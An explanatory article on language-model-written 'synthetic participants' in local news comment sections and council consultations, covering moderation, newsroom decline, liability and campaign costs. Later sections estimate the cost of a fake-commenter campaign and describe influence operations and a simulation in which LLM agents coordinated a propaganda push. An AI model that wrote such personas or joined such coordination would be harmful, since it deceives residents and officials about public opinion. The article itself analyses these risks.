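# Synthetic participants in local news comment sections and small civic forums

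## What are synthetic participants, and where do they post?

A synthetic participant is an account or named commenter whose contributions are written by a language model but presented as a person's own. It might be a "neighbour" who comments under a newspaper story to complain about a bus lane, or the signatory of a letter to a council about a building plan. Large social platforms have dealt with fake accounts for years, but local news comment sections, neighbourhood groups and council consultations are much smaller, so a few dozen comments there can look like the opinion of a town.

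A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which words come next. That text includes posts, reviews and complaints by ordinary people, so the program can imitate how they write, and whoever runs it can supply the street names and the grievance. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) compared 11,000 human posts from Twitter with machine-written posts on the same topics. They found that OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote longer posts than people did and used far more emojis, but both differences almost disappeared after fine-tuning, meaning further training on at most 2,000 real tweets. The topics were national and international ones such as abortion and Brexit, so the study is only indirect evidence of how well a model can sound like a resident of a particular town. Local details are probably the easier part, though, since a model can take them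 from the news story it is commenting on.

### Four kinds of "AI comment"

News reports about AI comments often treat four different things as one. In the simplest case, someone invents a persona, with a name and perhaps a history and a set of opinions, and a language model writes its posts. Murray reports in *Councils need to prepare for objection letters from neighbours that don't exist* that the chief executive of a London property company pleaded guilty to using AI to write objections to the nightclub Heaven from neighbours who did not exist.

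A falsely attributed comment carries the name of a real person who did not agree to it. It deceives the reader and wrongs the person named. The Administrative Conference of the United States' *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021), which contains non-binding advice to federal agencies, adds that the false name can mislead officials about what the writer knows, for instance when the comment claims first-hand experience. A person can forge such comments without AI, but a language model makes it easy to word each one differently. There are also questions about whether the people named in the comment campaign at Southern California's South Coast air district had agreed.

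An AI-assisted comment comes from a real person who chose to send it and used a language model to help write it. British planning has many of these. Duck (2026), in *What impact is AI having on planning systems?*, describes Objector, a service launched in late 2025 that produces objection letters based on planning policy, and even speeches for committee meetings, for £45. Duck also gives the case for it, which is that developers have always had professional consultants while residents mostly have not. But *How AI is slowing down the planning system* reports that one resident sent more than 500 emails, all apparently AI-written, against a single housing application in the Midlands. They included a 160-page "report" on the applicant's 35-page transport statement, full of errors and invented material. Another objector accidentally sent the council a whole conversation with ChatGPT. Both were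 nuisances to the planning officers, but neither pretended to be someone else, and a council that groups emails by sender can still count the 500 as coming from one resident.

Official definitions do not always distinguish these cases. In June 2021, before ChatGPT existed, the Administrative Conference adopted a definition of computer-generated comments as those whose substance comes from software rather than from humans. Today that definition would cover both a made-up neighbour and a real one who asked a chatbot to draft a letter. It is more useful to ask whether the named person exists and whether that person chose to send the comment. If a language model wrote the text and the answer to either question is no, the commenter is a synthetic participant.

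Often nobody outside a campaign can tell whether real people chose to send its AI-written comments. Peters, in *Drowning in AI tide*, reports that a confirmed AI-driven campaign produced at least 1,588 objections to one Manchester planning application in 2025, but does not say whether 1,588 residents chose to send them. Until somebody checks the names, the figure is evidence that people used AI, but it is very little help in judging whether the objectors were real.

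The fourth kind is a bot that declares itself. Graham Media Group, a Detroit-based broadcaster with seven local television stations, developed one called "First Dibs" in 2023. Nieman Lab's *Want a better comments section?* (2023) explains that the software used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to read a news story and write an open, positive question for the comment section. For a story about a school lockdown, it asked readers how important they thought it was for the authorities to act quickly and investigate threats thoroughly. Because it only asked questions, it had little opportunity to state false facts. After early tests, the team had it write five questions per story for the journalist to choose from. In its own account, on the website of NYU's engineering school, the team promised to label every comment from the bot and said that the bot would not reply to readers, vote on their comments or moderate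 them. Graham also wanted another name for it because people disliked the word "bot", but intended to keep "AI" in the name.

It is unclear whether First Dibs still runs. Michael Newman, Graham's director of transformation, told Nieman Lab in July 2023 that it would probably go live that August. Graham Media Group's general statement on AI (2024) allows machine-written text in comments, subject to staff review, but does not mention the bot. Arc XP's *How Graham Media Group Uses Generative AI to Power Modern Newsroom Workflows* (2026), a software supplier's write-up of a talk with Newman, does not mention it either. The only use of AI in comment sections that it describes is a system that reads audience comments and picks out story ideas. Graham may have dropped the tool quietly, although an omission from a supplier's promotional article is weak evidence of that. The idea has continued elsewhere.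 Nieman Lab's *The Washington Post is launching an AI-heavy, subscriber-only comments system* describes AI-generated questions that invite subscribers to start talking.

First Dibs is a useful comparison because it uses the same technology as the deceptive cases. A model reads a local story and writes something for the thread below it. The question is labelled, so readers know that it does not come from a neighbour.

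### A false crowd

Organisers who use many synthetic participants are usually astroturfing, which means running an organised campaign that looks like spontaneous public support or opposition. Alloing, Fournier and colleagues (2026), in *Inauthentic Authenticity*, trace the word to Lloyd Bentsen, a US senator from Texas. In 1985 Bentsen received piles of letters against a plan to raise alcohol taxes, and supposedly remarked that a Texan could tell grass roots from AstroTurf, a brand of artificial grass, though the researchers are not sure the story is accurate.

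Alloing and colleagues distinguish astroturfing from disinformation, terms some scholars use as synonyms, partly because an astroturf message can contain verified information. Suppose that ten comments under a story about a proposed housing estate all mention that the access road flooded twice last winter, and that it did. If a rival of the developer wrote all ten under invented names, readers have still been deceived, because they now believe that ten separate residents are worried enough about the road to write in. Dawkins and colleagues make the same point about opinions, arguing that the sentiment in an astroturfed post need not be false and that the deception lies in faking the crowd. The aim is manufactured consensus, a false impression that most people in a community hold a view, and correcting the facts does not remove that impression.

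A campaign can be coordinated without being astroturfing. Walk Ride GM's *MMU/Unite Students Cavendish Street Planning Application* gave supporters a template objection to send to Manchester's planners about a blocked cycle route. The planners may well have received many similar letters. But the group published the template openly, so anyone could see who had organised the letters. It also asked people to complete the template and sign with their own names and addresses, so the signatures were meant to belong to people who agreed.

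### The venues and their moderators

Under pre-moderation, someone reviews each comment before it appears. With moderation after publication, comments appear at once and a moderator may remove them later, often because a reader has flagged them. Some organisations allow for both. Denver Public Library, for example, reserves the right in its *Comment guidelines* to refuse a comment or take it down afterwards. Pre-moderation takes staff time for every comment and slows the conversation. Moderation after publication takes less staff time, but a bad comment stays visible until someone notices it.

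An outlet has the most control over the comment section on its own website, where it chooses the software, sets the rules and decides who may register. Nieman Lab reported that web producers at Graham moderated comments as part of their job, with guidance from about ten people across the company, and that an outside service reviewed comments for 18 hours a day. Requirements for commenting vary. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Community Guidelines for Commenting* limit commenting to registered users or paying subscribers of its parent company's papers. Westword, a Denver outlet, lets readers comment once they pick a sign-in method and enter an email address and a display name.

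None of these steps shows that the commenter is a real person or lives nearby. The rules mostly target bad behaviour. An undated list on ClickOnDetroit, the website of Graham's Detroit station, bans libel, harassment, advertising and name-calling. It also bans impersonating others, but an invented persona arguably complies because it doesn't impersonate a real person. Readers have no reason to flag a polite, relevant comment from a synthetic participant, and moderators have no obvious reason to remove it.

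People trust these places largely because the participants are familiar. When the newspaper chain Gannett closed comment sections in 2023, the news director of its paper in Bloomington, Indiana, apologized to readers. In the apology, quoted in Poynter's *Gannett ends news website comments sections*, she wrote that apart from some spam, she knew that those using the section for discussion were "real members of the Bloomington community". She may well have been right, but it would be harder to know that now.

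On an outlet's social media page, the platform decides who can hold an account, and the outlet's staff can do little more than hide comments and block people. Staff may also miss some comments. Michigan Public, a regional broadcaster, promises to review "as many comments as possible" and removes offending posts after they appear. East Lansing Info, a small nonprofit newsroom also in Michigan, manages its Facebook page itself.

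Residents, rather than newsrooms, usually run neighbourhood groups and city forums, in their spare time and on Facebook, Reddit or Nextdoor. According to an undated biography on Deadline Detroit, one moderator of Detroit's Reddit forum also ran a video production company, taught programming to teenagers and football to small children, and organised a monthly social evening. Such a moderator may know the city very well but have no way to find out who is behind an account.

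Public comment is the formal channel through which residents address a council, board or regulator before it decides. Unlike newspapers with their comment sections, officials have a duty to consider what people send. US federal law, for example, requires agencies to consider the relevant material in comments on a proposed rule, and courts expect a response to any comment that raises a significant issue. The Administrative Conference therefore advises agencies to flag comments they have identified as computer-generated, or to store them separately, and to record that they have done so. Local bodies follow their own rules, which may require more identification. Walk Ride GM told its supporters that Manchester needed a name, address and postcode to accept a comment as valid. This requirement excludes comments carelessly sent without those details, but anyone can copy an address from a map.

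The number of objections also matters in this channel, whatever the formal criteria. Duck writes that the level of objection is politically important to elected councillors even when the letters contain little argument.

### Ten comments in a thread

The effect a given number of synthetic participants can have on a thread depends on how many real people are commenting. The synthetic share of a thread with *s* synthetic comments and *h* human ones is *s*/(*s* + *h*). Ten synthetic comments make up a third of a thread with 20 human comments (10/30), but about half of one percent of a thread with 2,000 (10/2,010). An organiser would need 1,000 synthetic comments to make up a third of the larger thread.

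The effect on the apparent balance of opinion is even larger. Say that 12 of the 20 residents favour a new bus lane and 8 oppose it. Ten synthetic comments against the lane turn a 12–8 majority in favour into an 18–12 majority against. In the large thread, with opinion split in the same proportion, the same ten comments only change the count from 1,200–800 to 1,200–810. The majority flips once the synthetic comments outnumber the real margin, which is 4 comments in the small thread and 400 in the large one.

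The size of the thread is what matters here, and a thread can be small even on a busy site. Graham's 120,000 comments a month, spread over six local sites, come to roughly 670 a day per site, and readers divide those among all the stories open for comment.

One side may also have very few comments even when the total is large. When a developer applied to build hundreds of homes next to a public garden in Salford, I Love Manchester's *Residents oppose plan to build hundreds of new homes* reported 1,048 objections and nine people in support. Ten more objectors would have barely changed the totals, but ten invented supporters would have more than doubled the visible support, though only to 19 of 1,067 comments, or under 2 percent.

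An organiser can try to dominate a large thread by sending thousands of comments, but the volume attracts attention. The Living Library's *Mass, Computer-Generated, and Fraudulent Comments* summarises a report by Steven Balla and colleagues on US federal rulemaking. The report's example of a mass response is an agency receiving thousands of comments when it typically receives a few dozen. Ten extra comments there would look like ordinary variation.

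## Why are local outlets and small forums poorly guarded?

An editor who has covered a town for years might well notice ten unfamiliar names under a story about a bus lane, but only with enough time to read the thread. Local newspapers in the United States, the country with the best figures, have been losing people with that time and local knowledge for two decades.

### Fewer papers and fewer journalists

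Every autumn, Northwestern University's Medill School of Journalism publishes a count of American local news outlets, and the 2026 edition describes an unusually bad year. The Local News Initiative's *Land of Lincoln, Land of Loss* (2026) reports that 170 newspapers closed between July 2025 and August 2026, nearly three a week. About 5,400 remain, 40 percent fewer than in 2004. The number of "news deserts" rose by 26 to 238. Zach Metzger, who directs the count, explains in the Local News Initiative's *Inside the 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026) that these are counties without any source of professional, locally based news. Many other counties would join them after a single closure. What Works' *Digital startups are a bright spot* (2025) reports that 1,524 counties, almost half the national total, had only one source in the previous edition.

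Medill found that only 75 new outlets, most of them digital, opened in the last year. Small papers already had thin margins, and their costs have risen while their income has fallen. Analysts expect newspaper revenue to drop by about 5 percent in 2026. The price of newsprint rose by nearly 18 percent in a year, and fewer than one in five Americans pays for news.

Traffic to local newspapers' websites has also dropped by 50 percent, according to Medill's press release *Medill releases 2026 State of Local News Report* (2026), reproduced in Editor & Publisher. The drop costs the papers advertising income and may make their threads easier to dominate. If genuine comments also fell by half, a thread that used to attract 20 of them would attract 10, and 10 synthetic comments would make up half of the thread instead of a third. The real effect is probably smaller, because commenters tend to be the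 most loyal readers.

Newspaper employment has fallen further than the number of papers. Newspaper publishers had 395,600 workers in 2005 and 82,200 in 2025, a drop of 79 percent, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment for Information* (2026). *The lost newspaper jobs of 2025*, from the newsletter reportearth, gives a preliminary figure of 78,800 for December 2025. It notes that these totals include all newspaper jobs, not just reporters and editors, and exclude people who moved to online outlets that aren't newspapers.

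A narrower measure counts journalists. Muck Rack, which keeps a large database of them, and Rebuild Local News, a coalition that campaigns for public support for local journalism, estimate the number of full-time equivalents in each US county. Rebuild Local News' *New Local Journalist Index Reveals 2026 Data on Local News Crisis* puts the national average at 7.8 per 100,000 residents, down from roughly 40 in 2002. At those rates, a town of 20,000 would have had eight journalists in 2002 and would have one or two now. A change of method makes the small fall since last year hard to interpret. The coalition also has an interest in alarming numbers, but the federal job figures show a decline of about the same size over a similar period.

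The index also analysed what local journalists wrote about in the first three months of 2026. In 82 percent of counties it found no article on transportation that mentioned a local community by name, and in 77 percent it found none on education. When nobody has reported on a local issue, such as a bus lane, readers have little to go on except what their neighbours appear to think.

### McClatchy and the Idaho Statesman

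McClatchy, which owns 29 daily newspapers in 14 states, laid off more than 90 journalists in September 2026. Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports in *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content* that one of its papers, the Idaho Statesman, lost 10 of its 18 reporters and three of its four editors. The nine people left to produce the paper probably have little time for readers' comments.

The company also cut the reporters who covered city hall in Tacoma and Miami. A city hall reporter attends the meetings where residents speak and gets to know the regulars. Few people would be better placed to suspect that an outspoken new participant in a zoning dispute isn't a real person.

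It is unclear whether McClatchy could afford to keep them. *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI* (Keierleber, 2026) describes a recording of a staff meeting that November, in which executives said that paid digital subscriptions had fallen 17 percent in a year and unique visitors 39 percent, and that local journalism was no longer a viable business. The chief operating officer said that part of the purpose of automating work was to "provide cash, frankly, to keep the business afloat". But according to Mills Rodrigo, when the union at the Idaho paper formally asked about the layoffs, the company said the reason was not an inability to pay wages.

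McClatchy may expect a better return from other projects. It is launching four websites, on true crime, the coastal South, the outdoors and college sports, and adding AI agents to its newsrooms' daily work. Checking who comments on a zoning story brings in no obvious revenue, so a chain with these priorities has little reason to pay for it even in a good year.

### From comment sections to Facebook groups

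Newspapers were giving up on comments well before these cuts. In *Why newsrooms are taking comments seriously again*, Whitelaw, who used to run the comments at The Times of London, recalls that by the mid-2010s about a dozen publishers, including Reuters, NPR and the Chicago Sun-Times, had closed or cut back their comment sections. Whitelaw says these publishers often claimed, without much data, that readers preferred to talk on social media.

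The Philadelphia Inquirer removed comments from most of its stories in 2021 because of the work involved in moderating them. It told readers that "anything short of 24-hour vigilance on all stories is insufficient", and that people it had banned often came back under a new username later the same day (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2021). This was before ChatGPT, so these people were presumably writing the abuse themselves. If bans often failed to keep out people the moderators already knew, they are unlikely to stop an organiser who can invent many names.

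The big chains followed in 2023. Gannett, now called USA Today Co., closed the comments at most of its roughly 200 dailies that February. Poynter reported that Gannett had relied on its journalists to help moderate comments and said it could no longer do so because of "changes in staffing". The company had laid off about 600 people in the previous six months and eliminated 400 open positions. MediaNews Group, owned by the hedge fund Alden Global Capital, removed comments from all its papers on July 1. In Axios' *MediaNews Group ends online comments for all newspapers* (2023), the chain's executive editor complains of spam, feuding and hate speech, but also says that pages load faster and rank better in search results without the comment software.

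How much of this was about money is disputed. The Denver Post, a MediaNews paper, had already tried full-time professional moderators and told readers that the moderators had not fixed the comment section. According to COLab's *Inside the News*, a column on Colorado media, the company that supplied the moderation blamed cost-cutting, while the paper's editor denied any financial pressure and said the hope of a faster site had swayed her. Neither was neutral, since the supplier had just lost a client and the editor worked for the hedge fund's company.

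Both chains encouraged readers to continue the discussion on social media. This was a poor substitute, at least in Columbus, Ohio, where a longtime Dispatch subscriber told Poynter that many of the paper's articles never appeared on its Facebook page. The Bloomington news director who apologized for the closure admitted that discussion on Facebook was often inferior.

Some readers will have gone to neighbourhood groups instead, though it is hard to say how many. The volunteers who run these groups can see less about each account than a newspaper's staff can. A newspaper that runs its own comment section can usually look up an account's email address and the internet address it posts from, but Facebook and Reddit show neither to the people who moderate their groups and forums. If ten "neighbours" all post from one office, the newspaper could find out, while a volunteer would have to guess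 from what they write.

### What comments cost

Just reading the comments is cheap. Suppose a local news site receives 2,000 comments a month and a moderator spends 30 seconds on each. That takes about 17 hours a month, which costs about $420 at an assumed wage of $25 an hour.

Comments arrive at all hours, and the Inquirer thought it necessary to have one person constantly on watch. That takes about 730 hours a month, more than 40 times as long as reading the comments, and costs about $18,000 at the same wage. Someone who works 40 hours a week covers less than a quarter of the week's 168 hours. The Times of London had six moderators to cover the whole week, which Whitelaw calls lean.

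| Task in an average month | Hours | Cost at $25 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Reading 2,000 comments for 30 seconds each | 17 | $420 |
| Looking up 100 new commenters for 10 minutes each | 17 | $420 |
| Keeping one moderator on duty at all times | 730 | $18,000 |

A small outlet can avoid the largest of these bills through pre-moderation, because comments sent at night wait until somebody comes to work, but this slows the conversation. A larger outlet may not be able to afford even to pay people to read the comments. Reading Graham Media Group's 120,000 comments a month at the same speed would take 1,000 hours, the work of about six full-time people.

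A moderator can spot an insult or an advertisement in thirty seconds, but usually can't tell in that time whether the commenter is a real person. The second row of the table assumes that 100 people a month comment for the first time and that a moderator spends ten minutes looking up each of them. These checks would double the cost of reading, and the results would often be unclear because plenty of real residents leave little trace online. An organiser can also generate a comment for a fraction of a cent, while the half minute a moderator spends reading it costs about 21 cents at this wage.

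Software can take over some of the reading. The best-known free tool is Perspective, from Google's Jigsaw unit, which since 2017 has scored comments by how likely readers are to find them toxic. Google has announced that it will end the service after 2026, so outlets that rely on it have only weeks to find a replacement, and may have to pay for one. Perspective has never been much use against synthetic participants, because a polite comment from an invented neighbour gets a low toxicity score. But it can sort out the abuse, which leaves moderators more time for everything else.

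### What comments earn

Stroud, Murray and Kim, researchers at the University of Texas at Austin, assigned 24 Gannett newsrooms to one of four arrangements. Some turned off comments, some kept their existing Facebook commenting system, and the rest switched to Coral, which requires registration, with comments open either to all registered readers or only to subscribers. Poynter reports that readers spent less time on the sites that removed comments. Most did not notice the change, but those who did largely said it made the site worse. Gannett enabled comments in 2020 after the experiment, then closed most of them three years later.

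Data from publishers with many subscribers make comments look even more valuable. The Financial Times found that commenters are up to 48 times more engaged than other readers, and regular commenters at The Times read more articles and renewed their subscriptions. These figures are weaker evidence than the experiment, because keen readers are more likely to comment in the first place. But the experiment measured time on the site, not income.

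Moderation might still pay for itself at a small paper. If a subscription brings in $10 a month, keeping 42 subscribers from leaving would cover the $420 it costs to read 2,000 comments. Dan McCormick, who has led campaigns on tax and zoning issues in Columbus, told Poynter that he had kept his online subscription to the Dispatch to read the comments and saw no point in it without them. But a paper can't easily tell how many readers are like him, and the revenue from their renewals comes months later, while the moderator has to be paid now. Even at The Times, Whitelaw never persuaded the people in charge of the money to fund more staff or better software, because the returns weren't obvious to them.

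Comments have nevertheless been coming back, in what Whitelaw calls a "mini renaissance". In late 2024, The Washington Post relaunched its comments for subscribers only, and the technology magazine WIRED made commenting part of an improved subscription. Publishers that now depend less on advertising want to give people reasons to keep paying, and a good discussion can be one. Limiting comments to subscribers also leaves fewer to moderate and requires a payment for each account, which may help keep out invented commenters.

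Whitelaw's examples are all national or international publications. The evidence for local papers is patchier. The Daily Camera in Boulder, Colorado, closed its comments in 2016 and brought them back in 2022, and Gannett let about a dozen of its larger local sites keep theirs. A paper with few subscribers also gains less from limiting comments to them. If only a handful of people post, anyone willing to buy a few subscriptions could still shift the balance of the discussion.

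### Liability for readers' comments

American outlets mostly don't have to pay damages for their readers' comments, so they have one less reason to watch them. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, a website's operator is not treated as the publisher of what its users post. The protection applies whether or not the operator moderates, so a newspaper can leave its comment section unattended without much legal risk.

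In Europe, a site's liability for its readers' comments depends on the comment and on the outlet. In *Delfi v. Estonia* (2015), the European Court of Human Rights accepted a ruling that held a news portal liable for threats and hate speech in comments about a ferry company's owner. The portal removed the comments on the day it received a complaint, but they had been online for about six weeks. A year later, in *MTE and Index.hu v. Hungary*, the same court sided with two website operators because the comments were vulgar but were not hate speech or incitement to violence. The judges in *Delfi* stressed that the portal was large and commercial, which suggests that they might expect less of a small local site.

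In England and Wales, the Defamation Act 2013 gives website operators a defence for comments that other people post, and they don't lose it merely by moderating. But if the person defamed can't identify the commenter, the operator has to follow a set procedure after a complaint to keep the defence. This gives operators a modest incentive to know who their commenters are. British outlets also have to worry about contempt of court, because a reader's comment could prejudice a trial. Whitelaw remembers having to decide whether to leave comments open under crime stories.

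Australia went furthest when its High Court held, in *Fairfax Media v Voller* (2021), that media companies were publishers of the comments on their own Facebook pages, even comments they did not know about. New South Wales and some other parts of the country have since introduced a defence for those who provide a way to complain and take reasonable steps within seven days of a complaint. The court's reasoning may well extend to a volunteer who runs a neighbourhood group, which is a lot of responsibility for someone who took on the job as a favour.

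These rules give outlets little reason to look for synthetic participants. The rules deal with comments that defame someone, incite hatred or endanger a trial, and an invented resident who politely opposes a bus lane does none of these things. Stricter liability might make the problem worse if outlets respond by closing their comments and the discussion moves to groups without professional moderators.

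### Local sites with almost no staff

Some sites that look like a town's newspaper have hardly anyone to guard them, or have an owner with an interest in local disputes. The Ashland Daily Tidings in Oregon closed in 2023, and Oregon Public Broadcasting reported the following year that someone had taken over its name and was publishing AI-written stories under the bylines of real journalists. The distinction between such sites and established papers is also becoming less clear. Mills Rodrigo cites a technical analysis in which AI-generated material made up as much as 20 percent of the articles at the Miami Herald and The Kansas City Star. In 2020, the Mount Vernon News in Knox County, Ohio, was bought by Metric Media, which runs more than a thousand local sites that rely heavily on automated stories. A joint investigation by ProPublica, Floodlight and the Tow Center for Digital Journalism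 reported in 2024 that fossil fuel interests were working to stop a proposed solar farm that had divided the county, and that the paper was helping them. The investigation was about the paper's coverage, not fake comments. But residents who wanted to know what their neighbours thought could not count on the paper to be a neutral host, and an owner who favours one side has little reason to look closely at commenters who agree.

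## What does a campaign of synthetic commenters cost, and what can it do?

A language model can write a comment for less than a tenth of a cent. To pass it off as a resident's opinion, the organiser also needs an account to post from, a persona that stays believable when a neighbour replies, some knowledge of the town, and somebody to supervise the work. These requirements now account for nearly all of a campaign's cost, because language models have reduced their cost much less than the cost of writing.

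### Text

Organisers used to pay people to write fake posts, and some still do. Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, estimated the cost from press reports about Russian operations, whose workers earned $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and wrote 5 to 25 posts an hour. A post therefore cost between 6 cents and $1.91, averaging 44 cents. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, could write one for about a quarter of a cent.

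Musser nevertheless put the possible saving at no more than about 70 percent, assuming a person would check each draft before posting it. If this person earns *w* an hour and can write *L* posts in that time, each post they write costs *w*/*L*. If they instead check a model's drafts α times as fast as they write, and a share *p* of the drafts are usable, each usable post costs *w*/(α*Lp*), assuming the model's fee is negligible. The model therefore saves money whenever α is greater than 1/*p*. For example, someone who checks drafts four times as fast as they write saves money if more than one draft in four is usable. Because models have improved so much since 2023, nearly every draft of a short comment is probably usable now, so the main limit on the saving is how fast a person can check drafts.

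Asia Business Daily's *Opinion Manipulation with AI?* reports a newer estimate, specific to news comments. Researchers at KAIST, a South Korean technical university, calculated in June 2025 that a comment written by GPT-4o cost about one won, or 0.07 US cents. At that price, it would cost roughly $145 to generate as many comments as South Korea's major news platforms receive in a day, about 200,000. An organiser with suitable hardware and a free, downloadable model would pay almost nothing.

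GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones vary widely in price, but the differences hardly matter for a small campaign. Five hundred comments cost about 37 cents at the Korean price and would cost $37 at a hundred times that price.

### Accounts and personas

Many platforms send a code to a phone number before they let anyone open an account. Sellers with large banks of SIM cards receive the code for a buyer, and researchers at the University of Cambridge track their prices for more than 500 platforms. The university's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives an average price per verification of 26 cents in the United States and 10 cents in the UK for the year to July 2025. The average was $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, and the researchers attribute these higher prices to more expensive SIM cards and rules requiring photo ID.

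These prices are for a verification code, which doesn't always produce a working account. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21 percent of the time with one large seller and over 90 percent with another. If a buyer had to pay for failures too, a 26-cent code that worked 21 percent of the time would cost about $1.24 per working account.

Local venues may be cheaper still. An outlet such as Westword asks commenters for only an email address and a display name, so accounts there cost almost nothing. Members of a neighbourhood Facebook group usually can't see where another member registered their account. WhatsApp groups are a little harder to enter unnoticed because members can see each other's phone numbers, and a foreign number would look odd. WhatsApp verification also costs more, averaging $1.02 worldwide compared with 8 cents for Facebook.

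A convincing persona needs an account with a history. Musser notes that maintaining a large set of accounts often costs more than writing the posts. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes internal documents from a Chinese operation that discuss giving Facebook accounts believable daily lives, with posts about lifestyle and current affairs, and keeping spare accounts in case the platform removed some. A language model can write the lifestyle posts, but a person or a program has to keep each persona's story consistent.

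### A month in one town

Suppose an organiser wants to post 500 comments in one town over a month. That is enough for ten under each of 50 stories. If a story also has 20 human comments, the synthetic ones make up a third of the thread. The organiser uses 50 accounts, each posting ten times.

The table uses the Korean price for text, the American price for verification and the $25 hourly wage from the earlier estimate for moderators. The assumed working times are 20 minutes per account over the month to create and maintain a persona, half an hour a day to follow the local news, and two minutes per comment to choose a thread, check the draft and post it.

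| Part of the campaign | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Text of 500 comments | – | $0.37 |
| 50 verified accounts | – | $13 |
| Personas | 17 | $417 |
| Local knowledge | 15 | $375 |
| Supervision | 17 | $417 |
| Total | 48 | about $1,220 |

Labour accounts for 99 percent of the campaign's cost, and would still account for 98 percent if every task took half as long. Each comment costs the organiser about $2.44, more than ten times the 21 cents it costs a moderator to read it. The organiser therefore has less of an advantage over the moderator than the low price of generating text suggests, at least while people do most of the work.

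Writing the comments by hand, at five minutes each, would raise the total to about $1,850. The language model cuts the cost of writing and checking by 60 percent, but the cost of the whole campaign by only a third.

The workers' location affects the cost more. At $5.50 an hour, around the middle of Musser's range for Russian operations, the same 48 hours would cost about $265. Ready-made comments are even cheaper. A 2022 study by one of the Cambridge researchers found that about ten euros bought 200 fake comments on a typical social media post. But a cheap worker abroad probably knows nothing about the town, and bulk-ordered comments are unlikely to mention the right junction.

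### Is local knowledge still an obstacle?

Streets, schools and councillors' names are easy to find, and a model can take the details of a dispute from the news story or the council's own papers. In the operation with the Facebook documents, the Chinese operators asked ChatGPT for comic strips based on a regional American newspaper's reporting about electricity auctions. They also had it write short comments blaming data centres for higher household bills, for accounts posing as Americans to post. Neither the comic strips nor the comments required anyone to have lived in the region.

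Organisers can also tailor messages to many places at once. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a commercial platform that used census data, election results and millions of voter records to target all 222 of Malaysia's parliamentary constituencies. The operators built it with Anthropic's model, Claude. This shows data can replace some local knowledge, but a constituency is much bigger than most towns, so it doesn't show that data can replace what a resident knows about their town.

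Writing fluently in a foreign language used to be part of the obstacle too. The clearest slip in OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) is a reference to Germany's "Svetofor coalition", from the Russian word for a traffic light. It appeared in an article on the campaign's website, and OpenAI's models had not written that article. The operators had told ChatGPT to hide any sign that they were Russian when it wrote their comments.

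Local knowledge that nobody has put online is still hard to fake, such as what people call the car park behind the church or which councillor fell out with whom. The decline of local reporting makes this harder for an outsider, because a model has fewer articles to draw on, but it also leaves fewer people who would notice a mistake. Short comments can avoid most of the risk, because a line such as "This will make the school run a nightmare" fits almost any bus lane.

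The more lasting weakness of an invented neighbour is that nobody has met them. In a village of 500 people, somebody may well ask which house the commenter lives in, but most residents of a town of 20,000 don't know one another, so an unfamiliar name is normal.

### Swarms

Most of the $1,220 pays for work that software might also do. An AI agent is a program built around a language model that can plan and act, for example by reading a thread, choosing a comment to answer and posting a reply. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) defines a malicious swarm as a set of such agents with five properties. The agents have persistent identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond, need minimal human oversight, and can work on several platforms.

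Older networks of fake accounts mostly repeated the same messages on a schedule, which made them fairly easy to recognise. Schroeder and colleagues argue that a swarm of AI-run accounts could hold different conversations in different places while promoting the same position, and could remain in a community for years. Their article in *Science* is a policy argument rather than an experiment, and it presents the harms as conditional. They also cite Russia's 2016 operation on Twitter, a large human-run campaign that achieved little. One percent of users saw 70 percent of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout.

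Persistence is probably the most valuable of these abilities in a town, because regular commenters become familiar, and familiarity is much of the reason people trust local forums. An agent that remembers its past comments can also answer a neighbour's question in March without contradicting what it wrote in January. This is the persona upkeep that costs $417 in the table.

Rapid experimentation, which Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to carry out on a huge scale, would be much less useful in local threads because they provide little data. Suppose one style of comment gets a reply 10 percent of the time and another 12 percent. By the usual statistical standards, an organiser would need about 3,800 comments of each style to detect the difference reliably. A campaign of 500 comments, split evenly between the styles, could reliably detect only a near-doubling of the reply rate. A swarm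 could still learn what works on large platforms and apply it locally.

### Agents that coordinate themselves

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can coordinate without a person directing each step. The researchers, from the University of Southern California and two other universities, built a simulated version of X with 50 agents, all running on Meta's Llama 3.3 model. Ten were operators instructed to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter accounts from the 2020 US election. Half of these users leaned towards the campaign's politics and half leaned against.

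Each run lasted 50 rounds, in which the agents could post, comment, share posts or follow one another. The researchers ran each of three arrangements three times. In the first, the operators knew only the goal. In the second, they also knew who their teammates were. In the third, they also met every five rounds to review results and propose tactics, which a separate agent combined into a plan.

| Average result | Goal only | Known teammates | Joint planning |
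|---|---|---|---|
| Share of operators' re-shares that went to teammates' posts | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Times ordinary users shared each operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments from ordinary users on each operator post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

Operators that knew who their teammates were coordinated about as closely as those that planned together. They repeated messages that had already done well and shared one another's posts, and some explained that they were doing so to support the team. According to the main text, they received no explicit guidelines for coordination, but an appendix describes the prompt that named the teammates as adding "explicit instructions for coordination". Some of the improvement in coordination may therefore have come from the instructions rather than from knowing the names.

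"Without human direction" also has a narrow meaning here. The researchers chose the goal, wrote the prompts, created the accounts and decided who was on the team. The agents then chose their own posts and tactics, which is the work that takes an organiser the most time.

The study provides little evidence about persuasion, because the ordinary users were language models too. It used one model and one hashtag, and three runs per arrangement are too few to establish small differences. Ballon reports in *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* that a later version with 500 agents gave consistent results, and that Luca Luceri, one of the researchers, stresses that it was only a simulation.

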